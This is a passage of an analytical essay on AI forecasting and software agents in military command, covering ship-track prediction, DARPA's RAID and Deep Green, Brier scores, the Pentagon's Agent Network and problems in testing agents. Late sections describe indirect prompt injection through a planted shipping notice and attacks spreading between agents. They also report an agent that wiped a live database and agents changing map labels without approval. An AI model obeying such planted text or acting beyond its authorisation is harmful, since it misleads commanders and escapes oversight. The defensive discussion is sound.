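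Learned traffic patterns narrow the search much further. Software can collect years of the positions that merchant ships broadcast and look up what earlier ships did from the same place on a similar course. Suppose 200 cargo ships have passed this point, and 150 followed a lane to the nearest port, 40 turned into a second lane and ten went elsewhere. If ships in the lanes make between 12 and 15 knots, they will be 72 to 90 miles along after six hours. In a lane five miles wide, that stretch covers 90 square miles. The two stretches together cover less than 1% of the original circle and should contain 95% of such ships. A neural network can learn the same patterns without anyone drawing the lanes.

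These predictions assume that the ship will behave like earlier ships. An opponent who knows that patrols watch the lanes has a reason to avoid them, and ships that switch off their broadcasts provide no routes to learn from. Suppose ten of the next 1,000 ships are smugglers and eight of the ten avoid the lanes. Software that correctly places 948 of the 990 honest ships and two of the smugglers is right 95% of the time but wrong about eight of the ten ships the patrol wants to find.

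Position forecasts are at least easy to score. Testers wait six hours and measure how far off the forecast was, and they can collect thousands of cases a week on a busy coast. They should report the results for evasive ships separately, although they will have far fewer of those cases.

### What is abnormal, and the Global Information Dominance Experiments

Anomaly detection software learns the normal level of some activity and raises an alert when a new observation is too far from it. It does not need a theory of what an opponent will do. Suppose satellite images show an average of 40 cars outside a barracks, with a standard deviation of 8, and the alert limit is three standard deviations above the average, or 64 cars. A count of 70 would trigger an alert, but the analyst would not know from the alert whether the cause was, say, a mobilisation or a family open day.

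Monitoring more places produces more false alerts. If software checks 10,000 car parks a day and the counts follow a bell curve, about 13 will exceed the limit every day by chance. Missed events are harder to count, because analysts seldom look at places that produced no alert. An opponent can also exploit a baseline that updates itself. If the barracks adds one car a week, the average may rise with it and the software may never issue an alert.

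The US military's best-known claims about prediction concern alerts of this kind. In July 2021, US Northern Command, which defends the United States itself, held the third of its Global Information Dominance Experiments (GIDE) with all 11 of the military's combatant commands. The scenario involved threats to supply routes such as the Panama Canal. The command's head, Gen. Glen VanHerck, told reporters that machine learning could track the number of cars in a car park and trigger a closer look by satellite. He said this gave commanders days of warning rather than minutes or hours, according to the transcript, *NORTHCOM Commander Gen. Glen D. VanHerck Conducts Press Briefing* (2021). Defense One repeated the claim in its headline, *AI Gives ‘Days of Advanced’ Warning in Recent NORTHCOM Networked Warfare Experiment* (2021).

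VanHerck's own explanation is more modest than the headline. He said the information already existed, but analysts had previously got to it late. His example was the radars across northern Canada and Alaska, where about 98% of the raw data had gone unanalysed until new software began to process all of it. On this account, much of the gain comes from looking at evidence sooner, which is valuable but different from foreseeing what an opponent has not yet begun to do.

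VanHerck gave no count of correct alerts, false alerts or missed events. The US Department of Defense's *Exercise Tests DOD's Integrated Deterrence* (2021) notes that much of the experiment is classified, so measurements may exist. Organisers could have taken them in the last of the three stages, when, according to The Watch (2021), real forces responded to simulated threats. Organisers know when a simulated threat begins and can compare that with the time of the alert.

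The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office later took over the series. After the thirteenth experiment, in spring 2025, DefenseScoop (2025) quoted an internal document in which officials described progress towards "bi-directional, real-time data flow" between front-line units and senior decision-makers. That progress concerns communication, and forecasts can still be poor when data moves quickly. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the wider effort to connect the services' command systems. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) found that the Pentagon had no framework for tracking progress towards its goals and that few people knew the lessons from earlier experiments.

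### What an opponent intends: RAID

The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has published much better evidence on predicting an opponent. From 2004 to 2008 it ran Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making (RAID), a program that tried to forecast what insurgents would do during an urban battle.

One part of RAID estimated each enemy team's mood and goals with a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities that change as observations arrive. It then simulated many "ghost" copies of the team to see which behaviour fitted the team's past movements. Another part searched through sequences of moves and countermoves, as a chess program does, and used rules of thumb to discard most of them. A third looked for feints and hidden forces. Kott and Ownby planned to count both the enemy actions that RAID predicted wrongly and those it failed to predict (*Tools for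 Real-Time Anticipation of Enemy Actions in Tactical Ground Operations*, 2005).

*Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) reports the first two experiments. In each game, 18 friendly infantry teams and five armoured vehicles fought 20 insurgent teams in one square kilometre of a simulated city. Human players controlled both sides. The friendly commander played each scenario twice, several days apart, once with RAID and once with a staff of four experienced people who supplied the same kinds of forecast. The insurgent players could not work out which they were facing.

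RAID forecast positions more accurately than the staff, whose errors were twice as large on average. It also spotted demoralised enemy teams 10 to 15 minutes sooner. The testers could score this because they had told some insurgent players which emotions to act out, information they would not have about a real enemy. RAID identified four of nine deliberate feints and the staff identified three, a difference that Ownby and Kott do not treat as significant. They do not report the number of false feint alerts, so it is hard to judge how good four out of nine is.

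The evidence that RAID helped to win battles is weaker. Commanders scored higher with RAID in 11 of 18 pairs of games, but they would do at least that well about 24% of the time if RAID made no difference. In the second experiment, the average scores were 75.5 with RAID and 72.3 with the staff. Ownby and Kott put the statistical significance at 81%, below the 95% that researchers usually require. The commanders also had to follow RAID's general recommendations for their own forces, so the scores reflect the value of both its forecasts and its advice.

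RAID had a large advantage over any system in a real war, because both sides knew the position, strength and movement of every force. The software also looked only 30 minutes ahead. The next phase was to reduce initial knowledge of the enemy to about 25%, and the last was to look five hours ahead. Kott, Buchler and Schaefer (2015), in *Kinetic and Cyber*, later reported that across the whole programme the tool's average error was significantly lower than the staff's. Kott had worked on RAID from the start, so this is a developer's account, but its explanation is plausible. Staff members often settled on a pattern they had learned earlier and discounted evidence against it, while RAID kept track of every team.

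### How a campaign will unfold: Deep Green

DARPA's next attempt, Deep Green, was meant to help brigade and battalion commanders plan an operation and revise the plan as it unfolded. AFCEA's *Deep Green Helps Warriors Plan Ahead* describes the design shortly before work began in 2008. Officers would sketch and speak their options for each side, and a program called Blitzkrieg would simulate where those options might lead. When two forces met, it would branch into different outcomes, such as a quick defeat, an orderly retreat, or heavy losses on both sides, rather than calculate average casualties. A second program, Crystal Ball, would compare these futures with reports from the real operation and alert the staff when a bad one became more likely.

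The number of possible futures grows quickly. If each of two sides has three options and each combination can end in three ways, there are 27 futures after one round and 19,683 after three. Software cannot simulate them all in detail. Pratt, Franceschini and colleagues, engineers at the contractor SAIC, used rules of thumb to choose where a plan might branch, and gave the most computing power to the most likely branches. This is a sensible way to limit computation, but unlikely enemy moves get the least computing power, even though Deep Green's purpose was to reduce surprise.

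DARPA wanted to cut the time needed to analyse three options for each side from 30 minutes to three. It also planned to measure whether warnings came early enough to make commanders more effective. Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA’s Commander’s Aid* lists two tests or experiments in each phase. There appear to be no published figures on how much warning the system gave or how often the future it rated most likely occurred.

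The drawing tool is better documented. In a 2008 evaluation, one version recognised 73% of military symbols from sketches alone and 96% when users also spoke. Army Technology reports a third-phase contract for this interface, and the Army and Marine Corps later adopted it. The interface makes plans easier to enter, but its recognition rates don't measure how well the software predicts a plan's outcome.

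### A forecasting query in plain language

A language model lets an officer ask the system any of these questions without knowing which program will answer it. Suppose a watch officer types, "Will the ship enter the exclusion zone by 1800?" The model first has to interpret the question. It matches "the ship" to track 214, probably because the officer selected that track a minute ago, and assumes 1800 is local time.

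It then turns the question into data requests. One retrieves the ship's latest position, course and speed from the track database. Another runs a movement-prediction program to estimate the probability that the ship will cross the boundary in time. A third searches port records and intelligence reports. *The Agentic Database and Military Command* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) discusses a form of search called GraphRAG, which follows recorded links between people, organisations, places and events. GraphRAG might connect the ship to its owner, and the owner to another vessel that entered the zone last month.

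Suppose the database returns a position that is 40 minutes old, the prediction program returns 62%, and the search finds two reports about the owner. The model writes that the ship is "likely" to enter the zone and mentions the owner's other vessel. US intelligence analysts use "likely" for anything from 55% to 80%, so the officer cannot recover the 62%. The officer also cannot tell whether the model took its estimate from the prediction program, raised it because of the reports, or produced it with no calculation, because the sentence would look the same in each case. A more useful answer would include the 62%, the name of the program that calculated it, the age of the position and a warning that the program assumes ordinary merchant behaviour.

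Probasco and colleagues warn that language models can state false information confidently and invent reasons that match what the user expects. They also recommend that a system report that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators, rather than announce a 90% chance of an uprising. This wording helps only if the answer includes the number of cases. If unrest followed in 900 of 1,000 cases, the underlying rate is probably close to 90%. If it followed in nine of ten, the rate could plausibly be as low as 56%.

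Links to the sources help less with forecasts than with reports of the present, because a forecast can be wrong even when every source behind it is accurate. The mistake may be in the inference from the evidence. Annett and Giordano also argue that tracing an output to its sources is necessary but cannot supply the moral justification that military accountability requires. The question can also mislead. An officer who asks when the enemy will attack the bridge has already assumed an attack, and a model that answers with a time leaves that assumption unchallenged.

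### Calibration and the Brier score

A single outcome rarely shows whether a probability was right. If the ship stays out of the zone, a 62% forecast that it would enter may still have been reasonable. Testers need many forecasts to judge calibration, as they do with a classifier's scores. Events given a 60% chance should happen about 60% of the time.

Calibration alone is a low standard. Suppose ships enter the zone on two days out of ten. A forecaster who says 20% every morning is perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding when to send the patrol boat. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also rewards giving higher probabilities on the days ships come than on the days they don't. For each forecast, the tester subtracts the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) from the probability and squares the result. The score is the average of these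 squares, so lower is better and zero is perfect.

| Forecaster | Forecasts over ten days, with entries on two | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always undecided | 50% every day | 0.25 |
| Past average | 20% every day | 0.16 |
| Overconfident software | 100% on three days, including both entries; 0% on the rest | 0.10 |
| Cautious software | 60% on the same three days; 10% on the rest | 0.075 |

For the cautious software, the two entries contribute 0.16 each, the false warning 0.36 and the seven quiet days 0.01 each. The total is 0.75, which divided by ten days gives 0.075. Both versions picked out the same three days, but the overconfident one scores worse because it forecast an entry with certainty on a day when none happened.

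The score is much less informative about rare events. If one attack comes in 1,000 days, a forecaster who says 0% every day scores 0.001, which looks excellent. Another forecaster correctly narrows the attack to ten days, gives each a 10% chance, and says 0% for the rest. That forecast would be very useful to a commander, yet its score is only slightly better, at 0.0009.

Researchers now use Brier scores to compare language models with people. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test with questions on subjects such as politics, prices and armed conflict. In October 2025 the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 after adjustment for the difficulty of the questions. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, scored better, at 0.081. Models have improved greatly since then and may have closed the gap. These results suggest that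 language models can be capable forecasters in general, but they apply less readily to a battlefield, where the model may have little public reporting to draw on and an opponent is trying to mislead it.

The public evidence on military forecasting, like the evidence on Maven's targeting, is mostly about speed. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Elsewhere, Stanley said that the time to synchronise targeting in the Middle East had fallen from weeks to hours. The two figures may describe different tasks. The statement includes no score for any forecast, though Stanley concludes that "the question now is not whether it works".

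### The argument of *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*

Probasco and colleagues accept that AI can help commanders, but they want extra scrutiny for systems that predict human decisions. They compare such systems with weather forecasting. Meteorologists have good instruments, enormous amounts of data and a sound understanding of the physics, but their forecasts are reliable only about a week ahead. People's intentions follow no comparable laws, and observers have to infer them from words and actions.

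The data are also scarce and skewed. Probasco and colleagues estimate that there are at most hundreds of recorded uprisings to learn from. Armies hide their most valuable weapons, some better than others, so a model may have the most data on the least careful opponent. Simulated battles can add examples, but these are only as good as the designers' understanding of how people behave. Opponents and circumstances also change. Models that had predicted shopping and traffic well began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits, even though nobody was trying to deceive the models.

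Probasco and colleagues add that some uncertainty is irreducible, such as an opponent's next move in rock, paper, scissors. This is a good argument against promises of certainty, such as the Russian statement they quote about "eliminating uncertainty", but a weaker one against forecasting. The correct forecast for a player who chooses at random is a one-third chance of each move, and a commander would benefit from knowing that no better forecast is available. Real opponents are less random, as RAID showed over 30 minutes with full information.

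The shortage of outcomes to check forecasts against is a harder problem. Suppose software makes ten forecasts at 90% and seven come true. Perfectly calibrated software would get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time, so ten cases are too few to settle whether the software is overconfident. Few commanders will see even ten comparable offensives, and the opponent will learn from each one. A review that Probasco and colleagues cite found that, apart from physics-based models, few tactical or operational models had ever been adequately validated.

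Commanders make predictions even without software. A commander who keeps a reserve in the north has predicted that the south can hold without it, even if nobody writes down a probability. Human judgement is also a weak benchmark in some settings. Kott and colleagues describe simulated battles in another DARPA programme in which commanders assessed the information available to them correctly only about 60% of the time. The commanders also tended to overestimate how complete their picture was. In RAID, assessments were less accurate when the staff discussed more, though difficult situations may have caused both.

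This reply justifies comparing software with people, but it does not show that the software would forecast better. Probasco and colleagues hold that where observations are scarce, traditional intelligence analysis is more valuable because analysts understand the context. They may be right, but headquarters would have to record analysts' forecasts as carefully as the software's to find out. Scoring those forecasts might also help analysts improve. Numrich (2018) reports that about 2% of a group of 250 forecasters beat the benchmarks by as much as 30%, and that people can learn the skill. Probasco and colleagues already recommend routinely logging how decision-support systems perform. Adding the staff's own probabilities to those logs, recorded before they see the software's answer, would take little extra work.

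### When a forecast changes the outcome

Even a careful record has a gap, because commanders act on forecasts. At the 2021 briefing, a reporter asked VanHerck whether early warnings might become self-fulfilling. He answered that they would do the opposite, because earlier knowledge would give leaders time to telephone the other side or move forces as a deterrent, making a crisis more stable. He may be right in many cases, but an opponent who sees forces arriving could also conclude that an attack is coming and strike first. The software would then appear to have predicted the attack correctly.

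Suppose software gives a 70% chance of attack on ten occasions. The commander reinforces the threatened position each time, and two attacks follow. The forecasts' Brier score is 0.41, much worse than if the software had said 50% every time. Now suppose the reinforcements deterred five other attacks, so there would have been seven without them. The forecasts were perfectly calibrated for what would have happened if the commander had done nothing, and in that case they would have scored 0.21. Nobody can observe the five deterred attacks, so nobody can tell from the record whether the warnings were excellent or false alarms. If developers retrain the software on that record, it will learn to give fewer warnings.

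Testers can recover part of the evidence. They can run new software alongside the existing staff without anyone acting on its forecasts, although the staff's own decisions will still affect events. They can also score predictions about things the response is unlikely to change, such as whether an enemy unit has already loaded its fuel trucks.

Sometimes a commander's decision allows a forecast to be tested. In one RAID game, the software identified an enemy team on the friendly force's flank as cowardly. The commander chose not to reinforce the flank and kept moving towards the objective, and the team never attacked. If the commander had reinforced the flank, the lack of an attack would have been much weaker evidence of cowardice, because even a brave team might have held back.

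## What changes when software agents maintain the picture

An agent is software that pursues an assigned goal by choosing its own steps, sources and tools. An agent assigned to keep the picture of a coast complete may find an unnamed track, search the port records without success, request a drone flight and add the result to the map. Nobody has to ask for these steps or list them in advance. By contrast, the tracker in the crossing example repeats the same steps on every sweep, and the language model in the exclusion zone example stopped once it had answered the question.

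A script can also search port records and update a map, but it follows steps that a programmer wrote. If the port database is offline, the script stops or reports an error, whereas an agent may look for the ship's name somewhere else. A chatbot can interpret an unfamiliar request, but it replies and then waits for the next one. Many people in the US military already use AI this way. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) reports 1.5 million users of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI service.

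*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase et al., 2026) treats agency as a matter of degree. Its criteria are working without direct intervention, responding to changes, taking the initiative, and communicating with people or other programs. For anyone who has to check the picture, the choice of evidence matters most. Engineers choose a tracker's sources before they install it, so an officer can look them up, but an agent's sources may change from one hour to the next.

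### DARPA's agents, 1997 to 2002

Military interest in agents is much older than language models. DARPA's November 1997 call for proposals, *Agent-Based Systems (ABS)*, described existing command software as "manual, cumbersome, and exacting". The programme that followed, Control of Agent Based Systems (CoABS), looked for safe ways to control and coordinate large numbers of agents. In *Control of Agent Based Systems (CoABS) & DARPA Agent Markup Language (DAML)*, the programme's manager, Hendler (2000), described agents that would accept abstract tasks, find the necessary information, solve simple problems and act on the user's behalf. Associated Press' *Computer Robots Gather Intelligence* (2001) reported that the software could identify targets and present them to commanders much faster than a human could, which is almost the same promise the Pentagon makes for its agents today.

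The programme's largest tests concerned coalitions. In *The coalition agents experiment*, Allsopp, Beautement and colleagues list the problems that allied forces faced, including incompatible command systems and a great deal of manual work to collect information. The final demonstration, in October 2002, connected more than 60 agents from about 20 organisations for an operation in Binni, a fictitious African country. Some agents tasked sensors or fused data, while others planned logistics or looked for conflicts between plans. The designers grouped the agents into domains that matched nations and organisations, and each domain had policies on who could access its agents and information.

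Parts of this work went on to the US Navy. In *Control of Agent Based Systems Key Transitions*, Schmorrow calls a 2001 laboratory experiment for the Navy's planned sensor network "highly successful" and says it focused on interoperability (how well different programs exchanged data) and scalability (whether they kept working as their number grew). DELTA's compatibility trial also tested interoperability.

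In the 1990s, engineers generally had to write each agent's rules and agree on the format of its messages. A language-model agent can interpret a goal in ordinary language, work out steps that nobody programmed and pass tasks to other agents in plain sentences. This removes much of the labour that the coalition experiments were trying to reduce. But testers could inspect a fixed message format before the system ran. They cannot inspect in advance the sentences that agents write to each other while it is running, and the receiving agent may misread them.

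### Inside a language-model agent

Richard and colleagues describe a generic architecture, though they caution that a fielded military system may look different. Suppose a commander types "Keep the picture of this coast current overnight and report anything unusual" into the operator interface, where people set goals, see results and intervene.

The request goes to the orchestrator, a control loop that divides the job into tasks and calls the model, usually a large language model. The model reads the goal and the latest information and proposes a next step, such as a search of the port records. The model by itself only produces text, so the orchestrator turns that text into a call to a tool, which may be a database, a prediction program or a sensor. The tool's result goes back to the model as text, and the loop repeats.

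An agent's memory holds its working notes for the current session, whatever it saves for later ones, and the documents and databases it can search. For a large job, the orchestrator may delegate tasks to other agents, perhaps one for imagery and one for shipping records. Each returns a summary, and the orchestrator combines the summaries before anything appears on the commander's screen.

A single line on the map may therefore result from dozens of steps. An orchestrator can log every call, which gives investigators better provenance than they would get from a conversation between two staff officers. The log can show that the agent searched the port records and ignored an intelligence report, but someone has to read both the records and the report to judge whether the agent was right to ignore the report.

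Agents also change how a headquarters works, even if its organisation chart stays the same. Richard and colleagues point out that choosing which sources to query is a kind of decision right, because it determines what information the commander can reason with. An orchestrator that passes summaries between agents replaces exchanges that staff officers used to have with each other. Stored memory changes who knows what, since a new watch inherits context that would once have left with the previous one.

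### Agent Network

On June 25, 2026, according to MeriTalk, the Pentagon announced a programme to build software agents for battle management. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) leads the work with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe, and Central and South America. The announcement names two companies: Palantir, which is Maven's main contractor, and Lumbra, which makes software that coordinates agents.

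The department promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding, but its announcement contains no test criteria, schedule or error rates, so outsiders can't yet judge that promise. The department also says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

The second promise leaves a great deal to the software. CDAO says the project runs "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where a kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Suppose agents read 5,000 reports overnight and present three options based on 40 of them. The commander makes a real choice among the three, but the software has already excluded the other 4,960 reports, and a fourth option may have depended on one of them.

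Outside observers disagree about what agents can do. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* quotes Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, who wrote in 2025 that some tasks need more computation than a language model can perform, because a model carries out a limited number of operations for each token, or fragment of text. An agent can avoid part of this limit by working in more steps and passing calculations to ordinary programs, but each extra step is another chance of error. Illia Pashkov, who edits a publication about agents, told Defense One that agents can do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. He also described a company whose agent wiped a live database. A Pentagon intelligence security official outside the programme said that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge.

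The programme's present state is unclear. In summer 2026 the Potomac Officers Club, a networking group for defence contractors and officials, was still describing what Agent Network would do. Harper's account of a September conference, where the Pentagon's AI chief promoted Maven, does not mention Agent Network. There appears to be no public test report and no confirmation that a command relies on it in operations. At the same conference another official, James Mazol, called computing power one of the department's biggest challenges, because the department cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres. Agents that scan continuously would add to the demand for computing power.

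### Thunderforge, Airbus and a Brazilian proposal

Thunderforge, an earlier American project, is mainly a planning system. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, chose the company Scale AI to build a prototype with Anduril and Microsoft. The plan was for agents to help staff at the Pacific and European commands draft and compare courses of action. Scale AI advertises military agents that turn "Decisions in days" into "Decision in minutes" and models with "~4,000 years of all-domain knowledge". The first of these sales claims concerns only speed, like most of the public figures on Maven, and the second cannot be tested.

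Airbus is planning an "AI agent mesh" that would run on everything from soldiers' handheld devices to computers in regional headquarters. The company says it has defined about 90 specialised agents. One selects relevant images, sensor data and text. Another, the tasking agent, sends drones or satellites to collect more. Airbus wants to show the results on a map instead of in a chat window, and it intends the framework to prevent invented answers and make results traceable. It has given no measurements for either aim. Unlike a chatbot, the tasking agent would affect what the picture covers, because a drone it sends to one bay is unavailable to look at another.

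The most detailed public account of safeguards comes from researchers in Brazil. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) suggests a core that delegates tasks to specialised agents, each with access to only some tools and data. Agents would have the most freedom in administrative work, while in tactical work they could only give alerts and suggestions. A person would have to approve any recommendation that could affect operational or weapon systems.

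That approval gate does not fully protect the picture itself. An agent that relabels a contact from neutral to hostile has not recommended an action, so the new label might reach the map without approval. The commander would then judge the next recommendation against a map that the agent had changed.

Braga and colleagues propose a way to test a prototype, though they have not built one. In a simulated exercise, testers would measure the time saved, the quality of the recommendations, how many recommendations came with a complete chain of evidence, how often people overrode the agents and how long approval took. Buyers could reasonably ask the builders of Agent Network and the Airbus mesh for the same figures.

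### Why agents are hard to test

Richard and colleagues ask how much confidence existing test methods can justify. They separate the claim that a system is good enough, the evidence from tests, and the argument that connects the two. Suppose testers run an agent on 500 simulated nights and it keeps an accurate picture on 480 of them. To conclude that it will do about as well at sea, they must also argue that the agent at sea will behave like the one in the tests. Richard and colleagues think current practice fails at this step.

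They reviewed 26 documents, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices. They then worked out what each practice assumes about the system under test and compared those assumptions with seven properties of agents.

| Property of agents | What it could mean for a maritime picture |
|---|---|
| Persistent memory | The agent carries its notes from one watch to the next |
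| Objective flexibility | It turns from a search for smugglers to a damaged tanker without an order |
| Expanding integration | It begins to use a drone feed that nobody had connected during testing |
| Open-ended action space | It combines permitted tools in a way that no designer listed |
| Proactive information seeking | It chooses which ships and aircraft to query |
| Accumulated non-determinism | Two runs from the same data differ slightly at each step and end with different pictures |
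| Coordination and delegation | One agent summarises sonar data, and another treats the summary as fact |

The review found eight assumptions that these properties weaken. Three of them are that testers can specify in advance the range of a system's behaviour, its inputs, and the other systems it will connect to. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent proposes moving a maintenance unit and also a unit that is screening the main force, which would lose that protection an hour before going into action. A conventional method might class both proposals as "reassign a unit" and test only the maintenance unit's move.

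Three more assumptions concern stability. Testers assume that repeated trials sample the same process, that old results stay valid until someone declares a change, and that the system's objective stays fixed. An agent that reorders a commander's priorities may be responding correctly to new intelligence or may have misread the commander's intent. The new list can look the same either way, and Richard and colleagues found no standard test that distinguishes the two cases.

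The seventh assumption is that tests of the parts predict how the whole will behave. If separate agents prepare the supply, strike and reconnaissance plans, each plan may be sound on its own but assume a different position for the same battalion. The fault then appears only when the orchestrator combines them. Staff officers might once have caught it when they compared their plans. Testing the whole system is also difficult because results vary between runs. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than this ordinary variation.

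The last assumption is that a human operator can supervise the system, with an accurate understanding of it and enough authority and time to intervene. Richard and colleagues say agents weaken this assumption too, but they do not assess methods for testing it, because that requires experiments with people.

They reasoned from documents and ran no trials. About a dozen interviews with experts they found through personal contacts helped them interpret their analysis. Classified programmes may have solved some of these problems. The paper is good evidence that published test methods depend on assumptions that agents can violate, but it has no data on how often agents in a command centre violate them.

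Richard and colleagues think testers could still support narrower claims, such as that an agent is reliable in one defined role, that a separate program blocks certain actions unless they are authorised, or that results vary between runs by a known amount. They also want testers to examine the steps an agent took, because it can reach a correct answer unsafely or by luck. Another language model can grade those steps quickly, but the grader needs testing too. In one study they cite, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised such graders' false-positive rate by up to 90%.

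### A picture that passes from one watch to the next

In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent maintains the operational picture for a group of warships. It combines surface radar, airborne surveillance, submarines' acoustic sensors and allied reports. It also looks for gaps, decides which source would best fill each one and queries that source. When the watch changes, the incoming officers inherit an up-to-date picture.

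The agent therefore determines both where the picture is incomplete and what to do about it. Suppose the picture has ten gaps and the agent recognises six. It fills those six and reports that no known gaps remain. The report is accurate, but four gaps are still there, and an officer who relies on the agent's list has no reason to look for them.

Testers face a related problem when they compare the agent's performance in normal conditions with its performance under radar jamming. Suppose the agent mostly queries an aircraft in normal conditions but turns to allied reports under jamming. If the picture gets worse, the cause could be the jamming or the agent's choice of sources. The testers would need many more runs to separate the two, including some in which they set which sources the agent uses.

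A second problem appears when the watch changes. The agent hands over its inferences together with the observations, and in the scenario it does not mark which is which. Suppose that at 0300 an aircraft crew sees a fishing boat, and at 0430 a radar detects a contact 12 nautical miles farther south. The agent infers that the two are the same boat and stores the note "fishing boat heading south". The officer who takes over at 0600 reads one continuous account, although nobody has observed that the southern contact is a fishing boat.

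Mixing observations with inferences also makes an overall accuracy figure misleading. Suppose the agent reports 40 observations, 98% of them correct, and 10 inferences, 70% of them correct. About 92% of the 50 statements are then correct. An officer who assumes that each statement is 92% likely to be correct will trust the observations slightly too little and the inferences far too much.

The two problems can reinforce each other. Once the agent has recorded the southern contact as a fishing boat, it no longer treats the contact's identity as a gap, so it has less reason to send an aircraft to look. After several hours, the label may seem well established because no contrary evidence has appeared, even though this is partly because the agent decided not to look for any.

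Ordinary configuration control would not catch this. The software version is the same as on the day of the test, so nobody declares a change or repeats the test. Freezing the memory would keep the agent as it was, but would also remove the continuity between watches that the ships wanted. Designers could instead have the agent label each statement as observed or inferred, with its source and time. That would be easy for a single note, but it is harder once the agent has drawn an inference from several earlier ones, because the label must then include the whole chain.

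### Errors along a chain of agents

Suppose a report passes through five steps. One agent finds a ship in an image, a second matches it to a track, a third retrieves its records, a fourth writes a summary and a fifth updates the map. Each step is right 97% of the time, errors are independent, and no later step repairs an earlier mistake. The share of reports with no errors is 0.97 to the fifth power, or about 86%. Of every 1,000 reports, about 141 contain at least one error, although testing any single agent on 1,000 reports would show only about 30 errors.

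In practice, errors are seldom independent. The five agents may use the same model and so misread the same unusual ship. They may share a memory that contains a mistake, or search the same out-of-date register. Each agent also takes the previous one's output as input. Richard and colleagues note that an error can seem more credible each time an agent relays it, and that whether it grows or fades depends largely on how the designers connected the agents.

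Correlated errors do not necessarily lower the share of reports that survive every step. Suppose each step is right 99% of the time on the 90% of reports that are easy, and 79% of the time on the hard 10%. The average for each step is still 97%. About 89% of all reports now survive, slightly more than before, because the errors fall together on the same reports. But only 31% of the hard reports survive, and in a military picture the hard reports may well be about ships trying to avoid identification.

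Correlation does much more harm when one agent checks another. If both use the same model and the same photograph, their agreement may add almost no evidence, as when a second source copied the first one's hostile labels. A display that shows two agents agreeing therefore also needs to show what they have in common.

The same problem affects test results. If an agent remembers earlier trials, its trials are not independent, because an early mistake in its notes can affect every later trial. Testers who ignore this will report a margin of error that is too small.

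### When retrieved text acts as an instruction

A language model receives both its orders and the documents it retrieves as text. The orchestrator can mark which words came from the operator and which from a document, and developers can train the model to respect the difference, but neither measure guarantees that it will. If a shipping notice contains a sentence telling automated readers to treat a certain vessel as already inspected, the agent may follow that sentence as though the watch officer had written it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

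A hidden instruction differs from ordinary deception because it can change what the agent does with other evidence. If a ship broadcasts a false position, it corrupts its own track, and a second sensor may reveal the error. A hidden instruction might lead the agent to ignore that second sensor. Checking the format of incoming data does not help much, because the notice containing the instruction can be a valid document. An agent that chooses its own sources is more exposed, since nobody can inspect in advance everything it will read.

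Agents can pass such instructions to each other. Braga and colleagues cite tests in which attacks on groups of communicating agents succeeded up to 100% of the time when adequate safeguards were missing. They recommend that agents accept commands only from authenticated people in the chain of command, that material from less trusted sources be unable to change the agents' behaviour, and that software flag any drift from the authorised task for human review.

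Designers can also put a separate program between the model and its tools to block forbidden actions, whatever the model has read. This works well for an action such as redirecting a drone, which a rule can require an officer to authorise. It protects the picture less well, because updating a label is part of the agent's normal job and a false update may break no rule.

### Smaller staffs, and an objection from the National Defense University

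The best argument for accepting some of these risks is that present headquarters are dangerous too. In their CSIS study *Rethink Napoleonic Staff* (2025), Jensen and Strohmeyer argue that military staffs still follow a 200-year-old design and have grown too large and slow. In Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures* (2025), Jensen adds that big command posts give off signals that let an enemy find and strike them. His example is the "Graveyard of Command Posts" in Ukraine, where Russian headquarters became easy targets. If agents took over routine work, fewer people would need to work in such places, and those who remained could spend more time considering alternatives and what might go wrong.

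Jensen and Strohmeyer compare three designs. In the first, each section of the staff works with its own agent. In the second, groups of agents produce competing plans and the commander chooses between them. In the third, the Adaptive Staff, a small human team works with agents to continually revise plans as conditions change. The study rates the Adaptive Staff best against three possible Chinese campaigns: a blockade, a missile bombardment and a landing.

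The method is weaker than that result suggests. The researchers gave three language models more than 200 texts and had them help design the staffs, list their strengths and weaknesses, and assess how they would perform. Experienced officers then discussed the answers in three workshops of about ten officers each. No such staff ran an operation or an exercise for the study, and Jensen and Strohmeyer call the results "only illustrative". The three models' agreement is also limited evidence because they worked from the same texts and prompts.

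The study has close links to buyers and sellers of agents. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which now leads Agent Network, funded it, according to Jensen and Strohmeyer's summary in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*. Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, whose software the researchers used. These links don't make the proposal wrong, and Jensen and Strohmeyer recommend a long series of experiments to test it. One premise those experiments would have to examine, identified in an article in Military Strategy Magazine, is that language models are suitable for operational planning at all.

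Officers learn about a problem by planning for it, even if they later discard the plan. Jensen and Strohmeyer acknowledge that agents could take that learning away, a loss that would be difficult to measure. A smaller staff also has fewer people who might notice that the supply plan and the strike plan put the same battalion in different places. Jensen and Strohmeyer want the remaining officers to audit the agents' recommendations and take over when networks fail. Those officers would need to keep up skills that the agents had made less necessary day to day.

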